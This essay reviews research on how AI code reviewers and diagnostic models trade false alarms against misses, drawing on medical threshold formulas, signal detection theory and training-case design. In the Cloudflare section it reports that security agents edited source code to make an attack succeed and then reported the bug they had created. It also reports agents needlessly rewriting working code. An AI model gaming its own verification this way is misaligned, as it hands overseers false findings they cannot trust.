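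Some loops never ended. In one, Gemini flagged a program's formula for the length of part of an address as wrong and removed a "+ 1" from it. In the next round, it flagged the new formula as wrong and put the "+ 1" back. The model had no memory of the previous round and always gave the same response to the same program, so it would have repeated these two edits forever. Some cycles alternated between a working program and a broken one, so whether the final version worked would depend on when somebody stopped the loop.

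Wang-Lin and colleagues also examined Qwen's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of its network produces as it processes a program. They averaged the activations for programs that Qwen classified with high confidence as having a bug, did the same for programs it classified with high confidence as having none, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that they could add to or subtract from the activations while the model ran, which is called steering.

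Subtracting the direction stopped the model from editing, so it left every correct program intact and repaired none of the faulty ones. In a toy example, Qwen accepted a program that printed "Hello, Word!" as correct. Adding the direction made the model report more bugs, even in a program that printed "Hello, World!" properly. It said in a single sentence that this program was correct and that it contained a bug. It also tried to replace lines that did not exist.

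This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can have an internal setting for how readily it finds fault. But Wang-Lin and colleagues built the direction from Qwen's opinions about the programs, whether or not they were right. Steering along it is like moving the cut-off on a blood test, and at the strength they used, it removed the needed edits as well as the needless ones. They steered only Qwen, and both models in the study are small and old by late-2026 standards, so stronger models that can run tests may do much less damage.

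### A test where models miss the illness

Unlike these results, a medical benchmark suggests that language models don't always lean toward finding problems. In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used intensive-care records to ask 13 models whether each patient had a particular diagnosis, such as pneumonia or a clotting disorder. The models received up to 448 pieces of information, including blood tests, vital signs and other conditions, with measurements from the first 24 hours of intensive care.

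All 13 models were better at recognising patients without the diagnosis than patients with it. GPT-4o did best on both, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 75%. Yu and colleagues call this a bias towards "healthy" predictions, but the "healthy" patients here are people in intensive care whose records lack the diagnosis in question, and they may be dying of something else.

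The test's instructions also required a "yes" or "no" even when the model was uncertain, and ruled out phrases such as "unable to judge". Some of the diagnoses, including sleep disorders and worn vertebrae in the neck, are hard to establish from a day of blood tests and vital signs. The honest answer might then be "undetermined", but a model that had to choose could reasonably say "no" for lack of evidence. Yu and colleagues had three doctors review samples of the data, and the doctors agreed that it was enough for a reliable diagnosis. Missing evidence is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, though the doctors did not check all 200 diagnoses.

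Yu and colleagues also recorded how confident each model was that the patient had the diagnosis, and part of the gap came from the cut-off for answering "yes". With the usual cut-off of 50%, the models missed many sick patients. Lowering it to between 43% and 48%, where the rates of missed diagnoses and false alarms were equal, raised sensitivity by 10 to 15 percentage points but also caused more false alarms. The models had rated some of the missed patients as fairly likely to be ill but still answered "no".

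Individual mistakes went in both directions. Gemini 2.5 wrongly diagnosed a sleep disorder in a 78-year-old with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its stated reasons were the noise and lighting of the ward and the need to favour the diagnosis to avoid missing something. Scheff found the same rule among doctors, but the model's overall tendency was the opposite.

### What decides the direction

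Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited working code in most of its runs on Mehta's test, but missed about two-thirds of the diagnoses in SUP-MIMIC. So the direction of error can't be a fixed trait of the model, and any explanation has to account for the task as well.

Gloaguen and colleagues blame training that almost never rewards a model for leaving code alone. An agent trained this way would learn that a finished task includes a patch, which would explain why it edits code even after recognising that the bug is gone. Such training would also explain why telling the agent that it may change nothing works so well, and why the same model might behave differently in medicine, where its training was presumably different.

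The results of the partial-fix test don't fit this explanation well. An agent that had simply learned to produce patches should have edited the half-fixed programs, but Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini left more than 70% of them unedited when given only the bug report. Training may have taught a more specific habit, or the agents may have had a separate weakness in judging other people's repairs. Without a training experiment, the explanation remains a plausible guess.

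Another possible cause is deference. A model that tends to accept what it reads will believe a bug report and look for something to fix. The ETH Zurich post found that models' restraint when a bug had already been fixed followed their scores on a test of whether they push back against nonsensical requests, not their coding ability. Outdated instructions have a similar effect. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an old instruction file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped the rewriting. Agents also damage correct work when somebody wrongly blames it for a failure. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, and the worst did this in up to 60% of runs.

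Yet models find imaginary faults even when nobody has suggested one. Wang-Lin and colleagues told their models that the program might be free of bugs, and the models still broke working programs. Salesforce reports that telling the strongest models a bug exists makes little difference to how well they do. This is only weak evidence against deference, because believing a true statement about a bug is different from believing a false one. Deference probably makes false alarms more common in coding, but it can't be the only cause.

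The wording of the task has the best experimental support as an influence on which way a model errs, because researchers can change it while holding the model and the cases constant. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave models matched pairs of correct and faulty programs and asked whether each met its written requirement. One version of the task asked only for a yes or no, while another also asked the model to explain any "no" and supply a corrected program. The longer request made the models reject more correct code. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, calculates that the average false-alarm rate rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, while the miss rate fell from 11.5% to 7.9%.

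Farrag repeated the experiment with six models available in November 2026 and found a much smaller problem. False alarms rose from 10.6% to 16.0%. Some of the "correct" programs were actually faulty, and after their labels were corrected, the rise was from 3.7% to 5.9%. Misses stayed at about 1%. The instructions put the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have caused the model to reject the code. The model may have rejected more code just because a rejection would call for a repair, or it may have begun looking for something to repair in its private reasoning. Asking for a repair also has a benefit, since 93% of the repairs passed the tests when the models correctly rejected faulty code.

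The role that the prompt gives the reviewer also affects how many false alarms it raises. Ulesov and colleagues changed only the role in DeepSeek's prompt and tested it on 48 clean strategies. It raised no false alarms as an "auditor", 5 as a "skeptical reviewer" and 6 as a "risk manager". In the two suspicious roles, DeepSeek found no more of the flaws than it did as an auditor, and as a risk manager it missed two.

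A prompt's wording can make a model better at telling faulty cases from clean ones, or just less likely to act on either, and only a test with both kinds of case can show which. The instruction to make no change if the fault was gone moved GPT-5.4 mini towards inaction on good and bad fixes alike. The list of flaw types that Ulesov and colleagues supplied gave DeepSeek information about what to look for, and the model found 13 more flaws and raised 35 fewer false alarms. Their warning that clean cases were common then removed the remaining false alarms without reducing the number of flaws found. That warning was true of their test set, where half of the cases were clean. They did not try it on a set where nearly every strategy was rigged, and there it might have led the model to miss some rigged strategies.

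The false-alarm rate depends on the model as well as the wording. With the same prompt and the same clean strategies, DeepSeek raised no false alarms and GPT-4o mini raised 38. In Farrag's simplest condition, the rate ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna before the labels were corrected. Farrag also cites a test in which twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct hardware designs.

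Medicine and code may also have come out differently partly because the code question was broader. A model checking a patient for one named illness can raise only one false alarm, while a model checking a program for any flaw at all can raise one by misjudging any single line. DeepSeek's false alarms fell from 45 to 10 when it got a list of flaws, which is consistent with this idea, although the list also told it what counted as a flaw. None of these studies varied the breadth of the question separately.

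An experiment could separate the causes better than benchmark comparisons can. A researcher would give one model the same working, broken and half-fixed programs, sometimes with a report claiming a bug and sometimes with a neutral question, and count the false alarms and missed bugs under each prompt. Repeating this with two copies of the model, trained identically except for the share of training examples with nothing wrong, would show how much of the remaining difference comes from training.

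## Deciding how much evidence a reported problem needs

Once a developer knows how often a model misses faults and raises false alarms, they have to decide which mix of errors is acceptable. A model reviewing work rarely has proof that a problem does or doesn't exist, so the developer has to choose how strong its grounds for suspicion must be before it reports one. Doctors make a similar choice when they have to decide, without a firm diagnosis, whether to treat a patient or send them home, and medicine has a formula for it.

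### The action threshold

In the 1970s, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the formula for a doctor who has no more tests to order. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it using two quantities. The benefit, B, is how much better off treatment makes a sick patient, and the harm, H, is how much worse off it makes a well one.

Let p be the probability that the patient is sick. Treatment has a chance p of gaining B and a chance 1 − p of losing H, so it is better on average when

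p × B > (1 − p) × H.

Rearranging this gives the rule that the doctor should treat when

p > H ÷ (H + B).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If treatment helps a sick patient nine times as much as it harms a well one, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy. Scheff's rule that a doctor in doubt should suspect illness is right only when B is much larger than H.

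For a reviewer, the harm from a false alarm replaces H and the harm from a miss replaces B. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 4.8%, so the reviewer should report a suspicion that has a 5% chance of being right. Reports that weak would include 19 false alarms for every real fault, but together they would do less harm than one miss.

The relative harm of the two errors also determines what a null finding means. This reviewer says "nothing is wrong" only when the chance of a fault is below 4.8%. A reviewer whose two errors were equally harmful could say it when the chance was 49%.

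Doctors often don't follow the formula. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed five studies of when clinicians would treat tuberculosis. Health workers in Rwanda said they would want a 52.5% chance of the disease before treating it, and those in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh said 25%. Thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and its treatment were mostly below 6%. Omission bias is one possible reason, but including cost and regret in the Rwandan calculation raised the threshold only from 2.8% to 11.9%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. The formula may also omit things that matter in a clinic, such as shortages of staff and drugs.

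A developer who picks a reviewer's threshold by intuition could be just as far from the calculated one. A single threshold may also not suit every case. In a South African study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, doctors made decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. Their choices implied a threshold of 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient and 79.6% for a stable one, because a missed diagnosis is more dangerous for someone who is already very ill. A suspected flaw in a payment system should likewise have a lower threshold than the same flaw in a prototype that nobody uses.

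The formula also requires the probability and the harm to be separate quantities. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that they are not separate when doctors define a disease by the event they are trying to prevent, such as another blood clot. Doctors can then count the risk of a clot twice, once as the probability of disease and again as part of the harm. A security team would make the same mistake if it estimated the chance that a flaw would lead to a break-in, then lowered its estimate of the harm from missing the flaw because a break-in was unlikely.

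### When another test is worth doing

Usually the doctor can order another test, and a reviewer can run the program. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer add two more thresholds, reasoning that a test is useful only if its result could change the decision. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and do what the result indicates.

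De Rooij and colleagues give the formulas:

Testing threshold = (1 − specificity) × H ÷ [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

Test-treatment threshold = specificity × H ÷ [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

Suppose the reviewer for whom a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm can run a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The result can change the reviewer's decision only if the chance of a fault beforehand is between about 0.55% (the testing threshold) and about 31% (the test-treatment threshold). If the chance is 40%, even a clean result lowers it only to about 7%, which is above the 4.8% threshold for reporting, so the reviewer should report the problem. If the chance is 0.3%, even a bad result raises it only to about 2.6%, so the test can't justify a report.

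These formulas assume that testing takes no time or effort. Any time or effort it does take narrows the range in which testing is worthwhile, so an agent that can run a program in seconds should test more often than one that must first spend an hour installing it. A test also has no value if the agent ignores the result, as Sonnet sometimes did on FixedBench.

### Telling faulty from clean, and deciding when to report

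These calculations need a probability, and a model's stated confidence is often a poor substitute for one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research in the 1950s, offers a way to set the threshold without relying on stated confidence. It has separate measures for how well an observer distinguishes two kinds of case and for how much suspicion the observer needs before reporting a problem.

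A hypothetical reviewer gives every program a suspicion score. Clean programs score 0 on average and faulty ones score 2. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some clean programs look worse than some faulty ones. The distance between the averages measures the reviewer's ability. The reviewer reports a fault when a score is above a cut-off. The table shows the results at four cut-offs for 1,000 programs, 100 of them faulty. The last two columns give the total penalty, counting each false alarm as 1.

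| Cut-off | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 278 | 418 | 285 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 143 | 463 | 159 |
| 1.5 | 31 | 60 | 680 | 91 |
| 2.0 | 50 | 20 | 1,020 | 70 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 2.0 prevents 258 false alarms but adds 43 misses. The reviewer is equally able at all four settings, so the best one depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The lowest cut-off is best if a miss is 20 times as bad, and the highest is best if the two are equally bad. A developer can reduce both kinds of error only by increasing the distance between the averages for sound and faulty programs. If the average for faulty programs were 3, a cut-off of 1.5 would produce 7 misses and 60 false alarms.

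The best cut-off score also depends on the base rate. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is about 0.6 when 10% of programs are faulty and 1.8 when 1% are. The action threshold is a 4.8% probability of a fault in both cases, but reaching it takes more evidence when faults are rarer.

Prompts, training cases and rewards can all change how much evidence a model needs before it reports a problem. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that the company's security scanner's false-positive rate fell by more than half during testing. Without the scanner's miss rate, readers can't tell whether it got better at recognising flaws or just required more evidence before reporting them.

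Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues at Google measured this trade-off on real bugs in *Abstain and Validate* (2025). They wanted to show programmers fewer bad AI-written repairs. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe what a correct repair should do, given the bug report and the original code. A second call to the model then judged a proposed repair against that description. Accepting a bad repair is a miss, and rejecting a good one is a false alarm.

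| Repairs the filter accepts | Bad repairs accepted | Good repairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All those the model calls correct | 28% | 46% |
| The top quarter by confidence | 13% | 64% |
| The top tenth by confidence | 4% | 84% |

(The figures for good repairs are averages across bugs, so that a bug with many good repairs doesn't dominate.)

Cambronero and colleagues used the model's confidence only to rank the repairs, without assuming it was an accurate probability, and accepted those above a chosen percentile. A developer with labelled cases can rank a reviewer's reported problems in the same way, try several cut-offs, and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm.

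Writing the description first made the filter better at telling good repairs from bad ones, while changing the percentile only moved the cut-off. Without the description, a smaller share of the repairs the filter accepted were good, even at settings where it accepted the same share of all the good repairs.

### Two designs for reporting faults

OpenAI chose a strict cut-off for its code reviewer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they put precision (positive predictive value) ahead of recall (sensitivity). They argue that a slow or noisy safety tool protects nobody because people stop using it. They therefore accepted a modest loss of recall so that programmers would trust the reviewer's comments.

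Their rule for whether a comment is worth making adds a cost that the medical formula leaves out. Someone has to check every comment, including the correct ones. If S is what a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it and F the extra damage from a false alarm, a comment is worthwhile when

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0, which means p > (V + F) ÷ (S + F).

With S at 20, F at 1 and no checking effort, the threshold is again 4.8%. It rises to 19% if the checking effort is 3. For a small issue with S at 2 and a checking effort of 1, the threshold is 67%. If checking takes more effort than the correction saves, even a certain fault isn't worth mentioning. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

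The instructions to the reviewer range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, which moves the cut-off for reporting a problem. Giving GPT-5 the whole codebase and letting it run programs helped it find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Extra training on code review improved the results further.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

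A code change is only a rough sign that a comment was right, because a programmer may follow bad advice or ignore good advice. In a talk with the same title as the article, Trębacz (2025) recalled several comments that seemed wrong at first but proved right after an hour of close study. The usage figures also don't measure how many faults the reviewer misses. OpenAI has seen fewer changes that need a later bug fix, which is encouraging but indirect evidence. A strict cut-off makes the reviewer's comments more trustworthy, but it also makes a clean review weaker evidence that the code has no faults. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

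They use a looser standard for the automated checks that train code-writing models. They tolerate false alarms there to catch as many mistakes as possible, because no programmer has to read each alarm.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) applies similar reasoning to security flaws. It describes how the company, which protects and speeds up websites, searched more than fifty of its own codebases with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The company writes, "Ask a model to find bugs, and it will find them", whether or not the code has any. Most findings were hedged with words such as "possibly" or "could in theory", and somebody had to spend time dismissing each wrong one.

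Cloudflare tuned its search for security flaws to over-report. An attacker can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so a search that discards weak suspicions may miss a necessary piece. About fifty "hunter" agents run at once, each looking for one type of attack in one part of the code. Another agent then rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding. This agent has a different prompt and can't report findings of its own. Cloudflare found that having one agent try to disprove another's findings removed far more noise than telling one agent to be careful.

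Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the proof the company requires when an agent reports a flaw. The agent must state who the attacker is and what protection the flaw would let them get past, and supply a test that demonstrates the flaw on the original code. Cloudflare added the requirement to use the original code because agents had edited the source to make an attack work, then reported the bug they had created. A program that doesn't use AI checks that the files named in the finding exist.

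By then the search had produced 20,799 candidates, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Cloudflare added findings from another search, bringing the total to 13,841. Removing 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 misdirected or low-risk findings left 7,245 for its engineers. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in Cloudflare's code, so the company doesn't claim a miss rate, but it reports that one run of its original, simpler search found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together.

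Cloudflare also reruns any hunter that finds nothing, partly because a crash can produce an empty result. Rechecking only the cases where nothing was found could make false alarms accumulate, as in the New York tonsil examinations, but Cloudflare still validates each new finding.

Both companies try to keep weak findings away from people, but they chose different cut-offs, mainly because their false alarms go to different recipients. OpenAI's reviewer shows its comments to a programmer who is waiting to finish a change. Cloudflare's hunters send theirs to another agent, where a false alarm uses computing time, and a scan of a complex codebase can take hours. OpenAI's cut-off suits everyday changes that people must review quickly, while Cloudflare's suits an occasional search for faults that could do serious damage if missed.

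*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes Anthropic's own reviewer for everyday code changes. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, then a verification step filters out false alarms. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25. The reviewer finds something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, though some may ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

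### What a second stage adds

Suppose a finder has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. It passes everything it flags to a checker with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and the system reports a fault only if the checker confirms it. If their errors are independent, the combined sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The finder flags 40% of clean cases and the checker wrongly confirms 10% of those, so the false-alarm rate is 4% and the specificity is 96%.

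| Out of 1,000 cases, 100 of them faulty | Finder alone | Finder, then checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 95 | 90 |
| Misses | 5 | 10 |
| False alarms | 360 | 36 |
| Positive predictive value | 21% | 71% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 false alarms | 460 | 236 |

The checker removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but doubles the misses. It can't recover a fault that the finder overlooked, and any real fault it dismisses becomes a new miss, so the finder should over-report. The checker still needs a finder to search the code, however good its figures look, because they measure only how well it judges a specific reported fault.

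If the two models make the same mistakes, the checker will confirm many of the finder's false alarms. In the extreme case, every clean program that fools the checker also fools the finder, and every fault the checker misses is one the finder had already missed. The pair then has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, exactly like the checker alone, with 90 false alarms instead of 36. (Overlap reduces the number of misses from 10 to 5, because the checker no longer dismisses faults that the finder caught.)

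Language models share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers to a question. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one set of questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the models err on exactly the same questions. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

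Using models from different companies barely helped, since their errors were about as strongly correlated as those of models from one company. Pairing a leading model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07. But independent errors aren't enough if the extra models are weak. A majority vote of eleven strong and weak models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

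Choosing the better answer is a different task from looking for faults, but other work shows a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge had correlated errors, and that chaining them helped little.

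These results cast doubt on Cloudflare's description of its later review stage, in which a different model judges the findings again after validation. Cloudflare calls this model an "unbiased, adversarial third party". It may be adversarial, but it probably shares some of the first model's blind spots. In a version of the service for customers, the same model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, both hunts for flaws and validates them, according to *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation* by Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues, although Cloudflare staff check the output before customers see it.

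A checker can make different errors if it looks at different evidence, and *Abstain and Validate* offers some support for this. Before the agent attempted a repair, Gemini 2.0 Flash read only the bug report and predicted whether the agent would succeed. The filter described earlier then judged the repairs for the remaining bugs. Cambronero and colleagues tested both stages on 174 bugs reported by people at Google.

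| Filtering | Bugs left | Chance that a repair passes a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Prediction from the bug report | 39 | 21% |
| Prediction, then repairs the model calls correct | 33 | 29% |
| Prediction, then the top quarter by confidence | 25 | 35% |
| Prediction, then the top tenth by confidence | 12 | 53% |

The two stages together did better than either alone. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that seeing a finished repair makes the model easier to persuade, while the earlier prediction depends more on the quality of the bug report.

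The improvement came with the loss of many bugs that the agent could fix. In 20 attempts per bug, the agent could fix about 47 of the 174 bugs at least once, but the published rates imply that the prediction stage kept only about 17 of those 47. Every bug in the set needed a code change, so the experiment shows how filtering reduces noise but not whether it helps a model recognise clean code.

One of the filter's mistakes shows how an error can pass through several steps. A bug report asked for a change to how numbers appeared in one case, but the agent changed them in every case. The model's description of a correct repair also failed to limit the change to that one case, so the filter accepted the bad repair.

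Running the code can expose errors that two readers share. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) argues that because security flaws are rare, just asking a model whether one is real produces a very high rate of false alarms. It recommends requiring the model to supply evidence that an ordinary program can check. But a test can't settle every case. For data races, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, Google's filter added little once the repairs had passed a test that reproduced the bug. A repair can stop the race and still be unacceptable to the programmers, for example because it makes other parts of the program wait too long.

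Demanding proof can also lead a system to report that nothing is wrong when the case is undetermined. Cloudflare writes that it treats a finding without a working proof as fake, but a real flaw may be hard to demonstrate with the tools available. The company's system partly allows for this by keeping a separate category for plausible findings that someone must reproduce by hand. Agents can also request missing tools on a "wishlist", and the task runs again once a person supplies them. One agent asked for a machine running FreeBSD, an operating system, to confirm an attack from start to finish. Until it gets one, the evidence doesn't settle whether the flaw is real.

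## Choosing the training cases

The training cases affect how readily a model reports problems and how well it can tell a faulty program from a sound one. A developer can still adjust the model's cut-off for reporting problems after training. The closest human evidence on how to choose cases comes from people learning to read X-rays, where a teacher can control exactly how many normal images each student sees.

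### How the mix changes students' answers

Teaching collections of X-rays usually contain mostly abnormal images, though most of the images doctors see at work are normal. Breast screening is an extreme example, since fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer. Yet a radiologist quoted in *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* said that academic training doesn't normally cover "the reading of normal cases".

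In *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2019) tested whether the mix of normal and abnormal cases matters by teaching 103 Dutch medical students to read chest X-rays. Each student practised on 20 images and learned after each one whether it was normal and, if not, what the diagnosis was. Twelve of the images were the same for everyone. The other eight were all abnormal for some students and all normal for the rest, so the practice sets were either 30% or 70% normal. Nobody told the students these proportions. The students also watched a 23-minute lecture, either before or after practising, and then took a test of 20 images, 12 of them normal.

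| Result on the test | Practice set 30% normal | Practice set 70% normal |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, practice before lecture | 97.5% | 89.1% |
| Sensitivity, lecture before practice | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, practice before lecture | 52.5% | 65.2% |
| Specificity, lecture before practice | 58.3% | 72.8% |

Students who practised mostly on abnormal images missed fewer illnesses, and those who practised mostly on normal ones raised fewer false alarms. Twenty images were enough to produce the difference. The mix had no significant effect on how often students named the right disease. Every group did so for about half of the abnormal images.

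In terms of signal detection theory, the mix seems to have moved the students' cut-off without changing their ability. Averaged over both lecture orders, sensitivity was 97% after mostly abnormal practice and 89% after mostly normal practice, while specificity was 56% and 70%. On the bell-curve model, the average suspicion scores of normal and abnormal images were then about 2.0 standard deviations apart after mostly abnormal practice and 1.8 after mostly normal practice. (These distances are rough, because small changes in a sensitivity near 100% alter them a lot.)

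The timing of the lecture had a different effect. Students who heard it first had a specificity six to eight points higher than those who practised first, with about the same sensitivity, and read the test images four to five seconds faster. That looks more like a gain in ability. Similarly, when Ulesov and colleagues gave DeepSeek a list of flaw types, it made fewer false alarms without missing more flaws.

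Van Geel and colleagues recommend extra practice sets with the same proportion of abnormal images as everyday work. They argue that this is unlikely to cause more misses because novices already lean towards false alarms. In their own study, however, the miss rate rose from 3% to 11%. On their test, practice on mostly normal images prevented about 1.6 false alarms per student and added about 0.6 misses, which is an improvement only if a miss is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If one image in ten were abnormal, the same error rates would be an improvement if a miss were less than 16 times as bad.

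The Dutch experiment followed one from 2012 by Martin Pusic and colleagues, in which junior doctors practised on ankle X-rays. Those who saw mostly fractures became more sensitive, and those who saw mostly normal ankles became more specific. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (Boutis, Cano and colleagues, 2016), by some of the same researchers, summarises the result and gives the best mix as 50 to 70% abnormal. The best mix depends on how much each kind of error matters, so a developer can't simply copy those percentages for a code reviewer.

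### Difficult normal cases

A teacher also has to decide which normal images to include. *Lifelong learning in radiology* (van Geel, 2020) gives the share of students who correctly classified each image in the Dutch test. Most students misclassified two of the 12 normal images, with only 18% and 25% recognising them as normal. For the hardest of the eight abnormal images, 77% of students were correct. This doesn't show that normal images are harder in general, because the researchers had deliberately chosen obvious abnormalities.

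Boutis and colleagues used a more realistic collection of 234 ankle X-rays from children who might have had a fracture, about 62% of them normal. The participants, who ranged from medical students to specialists, gave 16,535 ratings and saw the official report after each one. They got 76% of the normal cases right and 52% of the abnormal ones, though for an abnormal case they also had to mark the right spot. Normal and abnormal cases overlapped a great deal in difficulty, and some normal X-rays were among the hardest. Normal X-rays tended to be harder if the child was young, if the outer ankle was tender, or if the image showed a secondary ossification centre, a separate area of growing bone that a novice could mistake for a broken fragment.

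Presumably, difficult normal cases help students tell normal from abnormal, while easy ones mostly teach that normal cases are common. A student who sees several ossification centres, and learns each time that the ankle is normal, may work out how they differ from fractures. Boutis and colleagues similarly suggest many normal images for novices and, for more experienced learners, mostly abnormal images with a few difficult normal ones. But they didn't compare training on difficult normal images with training on easy ones, so the benefit of difficult images is still a hypothesis.

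An experiment on hip fractures suggests that a training set can also be too difficult. In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues taught people with no medical training to recognise broken hips. People who practised only on images that earlier participants had often got wrong did worse than people who practised on the full range. The researchers had expected the difficult images to teach faster, because simple neural networks generally learn faster from difficult examples.

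The difficult set contained only 62 images, each shown four times, so repetition might explain some of the result. But in a separate comparison, people who saw 320 images twice did as well as people who saw 640 different ones. Difficult cases may be useful only alongside enough ordinary ones to show what is typical.

### What to expect from a model

The mix should have a similar effect on a model that learns to estimate the probability of a fault. If half of its training programs are faulty, its estimates will be too high wherever faults are rarer. A developer can correct them using odds, meaning the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault:

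Corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of a fault in use ÷ odds of a fault in training)

Suppose only 10% of the programs the model reviews in use are faulty. The odds of a fault are 1 to 9 in use and 1 to 1 in training, so the developer divides the model's odds by nine. An estimate of 50% becomes 10%, and 90% becomes 50%. This correction assumes that the model's estimates were accurate for the training mix and that the faulty and clean programs in use resemble those in training.

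The training mix doesn't have to match the real base rate of faults. If faults are rare, a realistic training set would contain very few to learn from. It may be better to train on plenty of both faulty and clean cases, then use a separate set with realistic proportions to choose the cut-off for reporting a fault. This is harder with an agent that learns only whether to edit, because it gives no probability to adjust. The training mix may therefore have a more lasting effect on such an agent.

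For language models, this is still a prediction based on the arithmetic and the experiments on people.

### Building clean cases

A developer can use one bug report, such as the earlier one about a crash on an empty list, to build several training cases with different right answers.

| State of the program | Right answer |
|---|---|
| The crash still happens | Fix it |
| Somebody has fixed the crash | Change nothing |
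| The fix is correct but looks odd | Change nothing |
| The fix handles an empty list but not a list that becomes empty after filtering | Finish the fix |
| Packages are missing, so the agent can't run the program or settle the question by reading it | Undetermined |

Because the same report comes with every case, an agent can't get them all right by believing it or by ignoring it.

The easiest way to build a clean case is to apply a known fix and keep the old bug report, as FixedBench does. Public collections already contain thousands of bugs with their fixes and tests, and an outdated report is a realistic reason for an agent to look for a fault that isn't there. However, if every clean case has a recent version history entry describing the fix, the agent may learn to look for that entry instead of checking the program. To avoid this, a developer could put some fixes further back in the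 history or give them vague descriptions. The clean label also covers only the reported bug, so the program would be a poor clean case for a reviewer looking for any fault.

Pairing each faulty program with a correct version removes many accidental clues. Chen and colleagues paired broken and healthy hips in the same way. From each X-ray of a pelvis with one broken hip, they cropped out each hip and flipped the left one, so that every image looked like a right hip. Because the broken and healthy hips came from the same patients and the same X-rays, a student couldn't identify the fractures from the patient's age or the X-ray machine.

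The students improved a lot with immediate feedback. In the two experiments that tested people before training, they began at about 56% correct, barely better than guessing. Chen and colleagues estimate that the best performers would match qualified radiologists after about 52 minutes of practice. The results were much the same on a measure of ability that isn't affected by a preference for one answer. The researchers did not compare paired images with unpaired ones, so the pairing may not have caused the improvement. However, Kok, van Geel and colleagues (2017), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Teaching Medical Image Interpretation*, cite other studies in which learning by comparison worked well for X-rays and heart tracings.

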